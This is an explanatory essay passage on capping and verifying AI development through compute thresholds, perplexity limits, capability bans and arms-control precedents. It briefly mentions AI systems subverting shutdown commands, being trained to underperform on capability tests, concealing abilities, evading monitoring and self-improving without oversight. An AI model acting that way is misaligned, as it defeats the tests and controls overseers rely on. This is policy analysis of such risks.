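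All three limits rested on a quantity that both sides defined in the same way. The exact number mattered less than the shared expectation that everyone would use it, which can make a partial limit almost as clear as a ban. The meaning of the numbers also changed slowly. Uranium enriched to 20 percent is as useful to a bomb maker today as it was in 1970, and battleships took years to build, so a 35,000-ton limit still meant something a decade later. For AI, it is hard to agree on a measurement and even harder to set a number that keeps its meaning over time.

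### What could a limit on AI measure?

A limit can apply to what goes into a model, what the raw model can do after the first stage of training, or what the finished system can do. These are the main candidates:

| Proposed line | What it measures | Who can measure it | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to build the model | The developer; outsiders can estimate | Use better algorithms, or train on a stronger model's outputs |
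| Named abilities | Whether a system can do certain dangerous things | Testers with access to it | Conceal the ability, or add it after the test |
| Perplexity | How well the raw model predicts text | Anyone with the raw model and an agreed text | Make the raw model predict worse and rely on later training |
| Capability score | Results on many tests after all training | Testers with access to it | Train the model to underperform |
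| AI's contribution to AI research | How much AI speeds up its own development | The developer, or auditors inside the company | Withhold records or choose a flattering method |

Training compute has the longest legal history of these, partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws use compute as a proxy for danger, much as the FAA used speed as a proxy for the sonic boom when it banned supersonic flight over land.

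Both laws use the threshold to decide which developers have extra duties, so putting it in the wrong place does relatively little harm. If it is too low, a harmless developer does unnecessary paperwork. If it is too high, the European Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. A misplaced threshold in a prohibition would do more harm, because people would lose a useful model or get a dangerous one.

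The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, proposed such a prohibition in a draft international agreement in 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below the European threshold but use six times the compute MIRI would allow. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times the cap. MIRI's cap is far below the best models in use, whereas the Washington treaty set its limit slightly above the best ships afloat. Countries would therefore have to stop training new models like the ones they already have.

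The low cap leaves a margin for error. MIRI would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of AI computing capacity. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an unregistered cluster would need around five years to reach the cap. This blocks the simplest way to evade the cap, which is to train slowly on a small system. Better algorithms would still let a permitted run achieve more each year, so the draft also restricts research into them.

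### Anthropic's models were smaller than outsiders thought

A disclosure in December 2026 showed how many advanced models a compute threshold can miss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outside estimates had been much higher, and Anthropic had also expected larger models. The company had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future ones would be much bigger, in a remark Willison (2025) reproduced that March.

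Some of the most capable models of 2026 would thus fall below California's threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and adds that the totals include the later stages of training. A reply notes that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more. That is a fair qualification, but California's legal definition of a frontier model still leaves out some models at the frontier, and its threshold needs replacing after about a year. Governments had the same problem with export limits on computers.

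The larger difficulty is that outsiders were wrong about how many operations went into a model. Nobody can count them by looking at the finished model, whereas a foreign navy could tell roughly how big a battleship was by looking at it.

### Banning abilities instead

Legislators can avoid these proxies by naming the abilities they fear, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone can easily modify to reach that level. The other covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

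The bill would also cover less capable systems that have "precursor" traits. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying it would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". According to the sponsors' summary, unauthorised cyberattacks are another example, and a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. The agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and individuals who broke the prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison.

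These definitions come closer than a FLOP count to the reasons for having a limit, but they are much harder to apply. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), describes the ban as covering systems that *exceed* human cognitive ability, which could come several years after systems that "match" it. "A broad range" of tasks is even vaguer. One prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualify, while another could wait for a machine that does everything better than anyone. Naval tonnage limits were clearer, since a navy that launched a 36,000-ton ship knew it had broken the rule.

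The precursor traits are narrower and so more useful. A tester can give a model a task, order it to shut down, and see whether it interferes. But passing shows only that the model complied in that test. It might behave differently elsewhere, or gain the ability to interfere when a user connects it to new software. The sponsors anticipated part of this by including systems that are easy to modify. A similar clause in the naval treaties would have covered the *Mogami* cruisers before they got their bigger guns, if the other navies had been able to prove what Japan intended.

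### Altman and Brockman's moving limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep people in charge while developers continue to build smarter AI. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a common measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

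Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and, at four successive points, gives the fragment that really comes next a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of those probabilities is 1/256, and its fourth root, 1/4, is their average in the relevant sense. Perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely fragments each time. A better model might give probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.4. In general, for *N* fragments with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

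perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Researchers usually report its logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss (pretraining is the first stage of training). Lower is better, and the loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.87 for the second.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is what's worth tracking. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

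Perplexity has one clear advantage over a FLOP count. If a new algorithm produces an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the FLOP count falls tenfold but the perplexity stays the same. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a comment collected by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, which a compute threshold doesn't measure.

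Altman and Brockman left out most of what made the naval limits work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Downes calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is accurate about the current proposal, which gives no number that a company could exceed, but it is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only after a company has proved something can still hold that company back.

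### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three faults with using it as the basis for a limit.

The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training on tasks and graded answers. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number:

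| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of the progress made in that period.

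Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Companies normally try to make their models look better on tests, but a cap would reward making them look worse. The British learned the *Gorizia*'s true weight when they checked it, but an outside auditor who repeated the measurement on an adjusted model would confirm the poor score and still not know how capable the finished system was.

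Finally, a cap on pretraining would shift competition to reinforcement learning, as limits on battleships shifted it to cruisers. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage of training. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks and simulated environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of model misbehaviour. Kaplan also raises the possibility that companies could get around a cap by spending the waiting time on better training methods, a point Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

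The companies do not yet share a unit for loss either. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights. Mowshowitz adds that models split text into fragments in different ways, which changes the score, and that OpenAI admits its test text was small. The naval powers solved the equivalent problem when they defined standard displacement. AI companies could solve theirs with a common secret text and a rule for scoring it, which would be much easier than fixing the gap that reinforcement learning leaves.

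Brock (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The naval precedent answers this fairly well. Tonnage did not measure fighting power, which also depended on armour, speed, gunnery and crews, yet limiting tonnage still limited battleships. A usable line needs a quantity that developers cannot easily separate from what other people fear. Perplexity currently fails that test, and would fail even if intelligence were a single number.

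Kaplan would instead track several measures together: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Using several measures resembles the London treaty, which extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines because capping battleships alone had failed. A developer would find it harder to game several measures than one. But rivals have not yet agreed on any number, and this approach would require them to agree on several.

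### Would superintelligence provide a sharp threshold?

Future AI may have a natural line even if present AI does not. Horowitz and Kahn allow for this with superintelligence. The usual route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. If that process took off, gradual progress could become abrupt. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Kaplan says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A rule against such unsupervised self-improvement would be closer to Schelling's "no gas" than any FLOP threshold is.

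The case against a sharp threshold is that companies are already partway through this change. AI does some of the research at the leading companies, and its share can grow gradually, with no obvious day on which the work stops being human. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. Although the acceleration was substantial, researchers could establish it only from later scores.

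Measuring the change from inside a company is difficult too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company also invited METR to examine the question and gave it unusually deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government that wanted to forbid automated AI research would need better evidence than METR could publish, from every major developer.

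Even if the danger did appear suddenly, we would therefore still not know where to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. If the danger appears suddenly at an unknown point, a safe limit has to be set well before it, where progress still looks gradual. Limits on uranium enrichment work this way. A bomb is a sharp threshold, but inspectors do not wait for 90 percent enrichment, and the line at 20 percent is useful because it leaves a margin. Inspectors know how large that margin is from the physics of uranium. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, so a cautious government would have to choose a wide margin and give up more useful models.

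Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a proposal that doesn't need a capability line. He wants companies to wait a set number of days after training a stronger model before using it for AI research. Outsiders would still need to know when training ended and which models counted as stronger, but a number of days means the same thing to every company and won't change in meaning as algorithms improve. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 over concerns about self-improvement.

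## Does dual use make limits impossible to verify?

According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the political feasibility of an agreement to limit AI can depend on how well states can tell whether others are complying. Critics doubt that states could tell, because AI is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Software that plans a retailer's deliveries could also plan an army's, and an inspector who finds it running in a data center may be unable to tell which it is planning.

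Dual use can't be the only obstacle, though, because almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use. Governments have limited warships without limiting cargo ships, and nuclear weapons without closing power stations. Vaynman and Volpe ask why such agreements work for some dual-use technologies and fail for others.

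### Two problems for an inspector

They trace the difference to two properties of the technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they put it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a military one. A battleship has armour and large guns that cargo ships lack, whereas a laboratory growing bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one growing them for a weapon. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat while appearing to do civilian work, so its rivals need better intelligence or inspectors inside its facilities.

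Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, determines how much an inspector will learn besides whether a country is complying. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and propose to inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors might also find out how many drones of every kind the other country could build in a war, which production lines to bomb, and how a commercial manufacturer designs its power systems. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it was honouring the ban.

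States can usually cope with either problem alone. If they can recognise the military version from a distance, they hardly need inspectors. If the technology has only a few specialised uses, they can let inspectors in without revealing much. But when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, verification requires inspections that no government wants to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

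To test the idea, they listed every technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or as a vehicle for weapons, and arrived at 24. They scored each as high or low on both properties. Five technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which made 29 episodes:

| Military and civilian versions | Use | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Niche | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
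| Hard to tell apart | Niche | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemicals, missiles before 1970 | Agreements on three, sometimes with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no means of verification |

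The pattern fits their theory, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 29 episodes. Only five fall in the dead zone, and victors imposed some of the agreements elsewhere in the table on a defeated country. Vaynman and Volpe also scored the cases themselves, when the outcomes were already known. The theory gets stronger support from technologies that moved from one group to another while the same two governments were negotiating over them.

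### Missiles became easier to recognise, and satellites harder

In the early 1960s, the rockets that launched satellites were often the same ones that would have carried warheads. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957 on a modified R-7 missile, and both superpowers tested missiles and launched spacecraft from the same sites. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. Either side could have evaded the freeze by stockpiling rockets supposedly meant for space and turning them into missiles later, so the American plan required each country to declare its rocket factories, give notice of what it would build, and let foreign observers examine the rockets before launch.

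The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately had their own doubts, having concluded that Soviet visits to the plants making re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal too much about American warheads.

By the early 1970s, military missiles and space rockets had diverged. Military planners wanted missiles that could survive an attack, so they put them in hardened underground silos in remote places. Space agencies, which wanted to lift heavier loads, kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from well-known pads above ground. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts described the two Soviet programmes as clearly separate. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers limited long-range missiles in the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979.

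The purpose of a satellite became harder to verify over time. The first satellites did narrow jobs in orbits that often revealed their purpose, and the United States was confident enough in its own intelligence to accept the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 without inspections. During the 1970s, engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. Armies also came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses came to depend on them for communications.

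Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which some Soviet analysts thought could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the overlap between weapons and other spacecraft made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. It added that the disclosures involved in inspection could create an unacceptable risk.

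Cold War hostility alone can't explain these failures, because the superpowers reached agreements on missiles during the same years. They signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, when the satellite talks had already run into trouble. They also agreed on elaborate inspections for missile treaties in 1987 and 1991, before and after the last failure.

The missile half of the comparison is harder to interpret. The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, because it was behind and expected to catch up. Satellite photography also improved during the decade. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate focused on physical differences between the rockets rather than better cameras. That is a reasonable reading, but silos in remote areas helped American analysts only because they had photographs of them, so the physical differences and the better photography probably worked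 together.

### A ban without inspectors

Biotechnology is the one dead-zone technology that states have agreed to limit. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Its negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors and because effective inspections would have had to cover laboratories and companies around the world. The United States signed anyway because it saw little military value in the weapons, had already decided to end its own programme, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

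Moscow disagreed and invested heavily in a secret programme that other countries found hard to detect. Negotiators tried for years to add a verification system to the treaty and gave up in the early 2000s. The treaty still lacked a working one in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. States can therefore sign a treaty in the dead zone, but this one failed to restrain the country whose compliance mattered most to the United States.

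The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections even though chemicals are dual use. Vaynman and Volpe gave chemicals and modern biotechnology identical scores, rating both as niche in the armed forces, widespread in the economy, and hard to sort into military and civilian uses. They attribute the different inspection outcomes to the two industries. Chemical manufacturers were already heavily regulated, and their processes were old enough that inspectors would find few valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies were protecting new research and fought inspections hard.

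Chemical companies also had a commercial motive to cooperate. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical firms could have lost $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have inferred it from the scores in advance. AI developers resemble the biotechnology companies more than the chemical ones because their training methods are new, valuable and secret. Governments might still persuade them to accept inspection, as they did the chemical industry, by making it a condition of access to large markets.

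### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Supporters of AI treaties cite nuclear inspections more than any other precedent, and there are two accounts of why states accepted them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use". A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, two processes the article calls unique to bomb-making. It argues that AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists discover drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. If this is right, the success of nuclear inspections is of very little use as a precedent for AI.

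The archival record that Vaynman and Volpe assembled suggests instead that no hard line separated civilian from military nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Extracting plutonium also has a peaceful use, since France recycles it as reactor fuel. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from an ostensibly civilian reactor. An American official had warned in 1955 that efficient monitoring might require complete access to plants and full knowledge of how they worked. Inspectors would not have needed that much access if military work had been easy to tell apart from civilian work.

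States could tolerate such access because nuclear technology was niche. Even a month in a reactor would teach an inspector almost nothing about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no fears about exposing their armed forces. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would assure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb and so had given no cause for an attack. President Johnson tried to calm the fears of industrial espionage by offering to open America's civilian plants to inspection.

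Later agreements kept to the same boundary. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was exposed in the early 1990s, states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers, but these did not extend to ordinary military bases. In 2015, Iran accepted some of the most intrusive inspections ever devised but refused to discuss limits on anything outside its nuclear programme.

The evidence favours Vaynman and Volpe. Klyman and Piliero are right that a country can buy its reactor fuel from abroad and promise not to make its own. The United States has pursued nuclear energy arrangements on this model with nearly 50 countries. But governments set that limit by agreement, and it was technically possible for them to break it.

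This correction both helps and hurts the case for AI treaties. States can inspect a technology even when its civilian and military forms look alike, so AI's ambiguity does not rule out verifying limits on it. But states tolerated nuclear inspections because reactors had little to do with anything else, which is not true of AI.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable obstacles. Any sign of a military purpose would probably lie deep in a system's code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Because armies and companies are building AI into so many other things, that access could expose weapons and products the agreement never mentioned. In their 2025 chapter, they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, since checking the largest models would probably require disclosing algorithms, training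 data and plans for using the models.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly argues that both the American and Chinese governments make a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap (NIPP, 2026). It describes AI instead as a general-purpose capability that states compete for by building up industrial inputs such as chips and talent.

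The prediction goes beyond the data because Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that improve weapons without being weapons, such as electricity, microprocessors and the internal combustion engine. Their later chapter puts AI in this category. Most of the excluded technologies would have scored as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no arms control treaty limits them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because states had little to gain from limiting technologies like electricity.

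That was a careful choice, but it leaves the forecast for AI without a direct test. We don't know whether inspectors could have enforced a limit on electric motors, because no one wanted one. Some governments may well want a limit on AI. The closest evidence, from drones and satellites, is discouraging, but unlike a language model, those are weapons or carriers of weapons.

Negotiators can also avoid part of the problem by choosing what to limit. Telling military from civilian use matters only if an agreement permits one and bans the other. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in space and under water, whatever its purpose, so no one had to decide whether a blast was a weapons test or an engineering project. A cap on the size of training runs could work the same way. Inspectors would need to establish how much computing went into a model, but not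 whether its owner meant it for hospitals or the air force.

A cap that applies regardless of purpose means giving up the civilian benefits along with the military ones. It also doesn't solve the problem of secrets, because the armed forces would have to let someone check their data centers.

In a 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. The missile silos of the 1970s show that policy can make a technology easier to distinguish, even though planners built them with survival in a nuclear war in mind. Under the proposal, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry a technical marker. Members would share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules.

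The silo precedent is weaker than it looks, because a silo protected the missile inside it. A marker on military software would give its owner no such protection, so a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their cartel requires the gains from cheating to be small and short-lived. Even if the cartel worked, it would make weapons that use AI easier to identify without limiting the models they use.

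### Checking the chips instead of the software

An inspector would have much more to look at while a large model is being trained than afterward. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the national security site War on the Rocks, Mark Daley of Western University in Canada describes a training cluster as an industrial installation. It contains thousands of advanced chips, draws a great deal of power and needs cooling and fast networks, whereas a finished military algorithm is a file.

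A state can use this visibility without asking anyone's permission. Vaynman's earlier article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that agreements resting on this kind of monitoring create no new risk of espionage, since the satellites would be taking the same pictures anyway. The superpowers relied on such monitoring to count missile silos. It would be only partly sufficient for AI, because a photograph can show that a data center exists and roughly how large it is, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

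Proposals for AI treaties therefore add checks on the chips themselves. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors track AI chips and verify what their owners use them for. Its drafters believe these checks would be technically sufficient today but expect advances in AI to weaken them. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist.

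Other researchers have examined individual tools:

- Inspectors could visit data centers now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as the most straightforward method and the one with the strongest precedent. But visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them. The most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.
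- Monitors could watch a cluster's connection to the outside world instead of every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to take digital fingerprints of the data passing through that connection, as raw evidence of how the cluster is being used. The inspected country would not have to trust processors supplied by its rival, or the other way round.
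- An agreement could set a threshold and require verification of all computing capacity above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to enforce such a rule. It covers only specialised AI chips, leaving aside consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

*How to Catch a GPU* also leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. That is a sensible division of research, but such objections were a major obstacle in the satellite and biological weapons talks. A government may refuse the access that a technically sound method requires.

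Checking hardware reduces what a government has to reveal, because a count of chips or a record of how many operations they performed gives away less than a model's code or training data would. The case for a treaty based on computing power rests largely on this advantage. Checking hardware moves AI partly out of the dead zone because inspectors can measure the quantity of computing instead of determining its purpose, which they could do only by reading the software.

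Better algorithms put that advantage at risk, so MIRI's draft would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such a restriction, including whistleblower protection, search warrants, ordinary intelligence gathering and reviews of companies' training code. Scher warns that some are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable.

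A foreign inspector reading a company's training code would see the kind of secret that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to protect. An agreement that covers only chips is easier to verify but becomes less effective over time. Covering research as well makes it last longer but requires the access that states are least likely to give.

### Better monitoring can be better spying

Even records about chips can reveal sensitive information. Daley considers a deliberately demanding example, in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors observe it. Declared runs could go ahead, so the agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it. To check the declarations, monitors might ask how many chips a company has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what data passes between them. They could use the answers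 to work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work.

AI makes the problem worse because it is good at drawing inferences. Bare compliance reports, collected over time, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of outages might show how reliable a country's data centers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records. The inspected country must also consider what a rival could extract from the stored data years later, with better models.

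Daley argues that these fears reinforce each other. A government worried about spying hands over less data. The other side is then less certain that this government is complying, so its politicians demand closer inspection, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because a tool that detects more violations may also reveal more secrets.

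The test ban negotiations illustrate the political half of this argument. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake, and each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of the ban also stressed a method of evasion that was real but difficult, and treated any chance of it as a reason to refuse. Negotiators eventually reached agreement by leaving out underground tests and banning those they could observe from a distance.

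No one has tried to negotiate the AI agreement that Daley imagines, so the feedback loop is a conjecture, though a well-argued one. The underlying trade-off has a longer history. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe it as an obstacle to arms control in general, and add that states have sometimes limited weapons despite it.

Technical methods might ease the trade-off. Nuclear researchers have developed "information barriers", which let an inspector confirm a fact about a warhead while hiding its design. They have also developed "zero-knowledge proofs", which can show that two objects match without revealing what they are like. Daley wants AI monitoring to meet a similar standard, which he calls filterability. The inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

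Researchers have recently measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley does not think this proves that a whole system could withstand a hostile government. He recommends that scientists from both sides start testing the tools together before any formal talks. An international group did this for nuclear test detection and took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

Speed also matters because a trained model can be copied. Daley points out that if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Naval inspectors who found an oversized battleship could expect it to remain a single ship.

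Even good verification would not guarantee an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, covered missiles that are among the easiest weapons to verify. Its expiry on February 5, 2026 ended the last binding arrangement for the two countries to show each other what they had (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). Vaynman and Volpe's theory describes which agreements technology permits, but governments may still decline to make them.

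### Stopping without a treaty

These verification problems concern agreements between states that distrust each other. A company can cancel its own training run without inspecting anyone, just as Congress ended the American supersonic airliner without inspecting the factories building Concorde. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design regulations, and that the laboratories' decisions about releasing a model directly affect the risk. A voluntary halt by one laboratory could therefore matter a good deal.

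A government restraining companies on its own territory is also in a much stronger position than a foreign inspector. It can demand records, search offices and prosecute managers who lie, and the secrets it learns are its own country's rather than a rival's. The dead zone is therefore not a reason to think that national limits on AI are impossible to enforce.

Verification becomes a problem again when one country's willingness to stop depends on what another is doing. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them, although the United States had no way to check Soviet laboratories. It was easy to act alone because American officials thought the weapons had little military use. A government that expected AI to determine the outcome of its next war would be much more reluctant to stop without knowing whether its rivals had stopped too.

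## Can AI be halted or recalled once it can be copied?

A government that can search offices and prosecute managers can stop a company from training a new model. It has much less power over a model that other people already have, and copying a model costs almost nothing.

The 100-billion-weight model described earlier takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An H100 running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so training would take a single chip more than four million hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost over $8 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. The trained model is a 200-gigabyte file, which takes less than half an hour to download over a one-gigabit connection. Four H100s have enough memory to hold it, so anyone who downloads it can run it for about $8 an hour. MIRI's draft treaty would not require anyone to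 register a cluster that small.

### A bomb design is not a bomb

Nuclear secrets have leaked too, with much less effect. In 1979 the US government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It won a temporary injunction but dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The information became public, but readers still had no plutonium or enriched uranium.

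They also lacked practical skill, which is hard to write down. Around 2000 the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who understood it had left. Engineers took years to relearn it.

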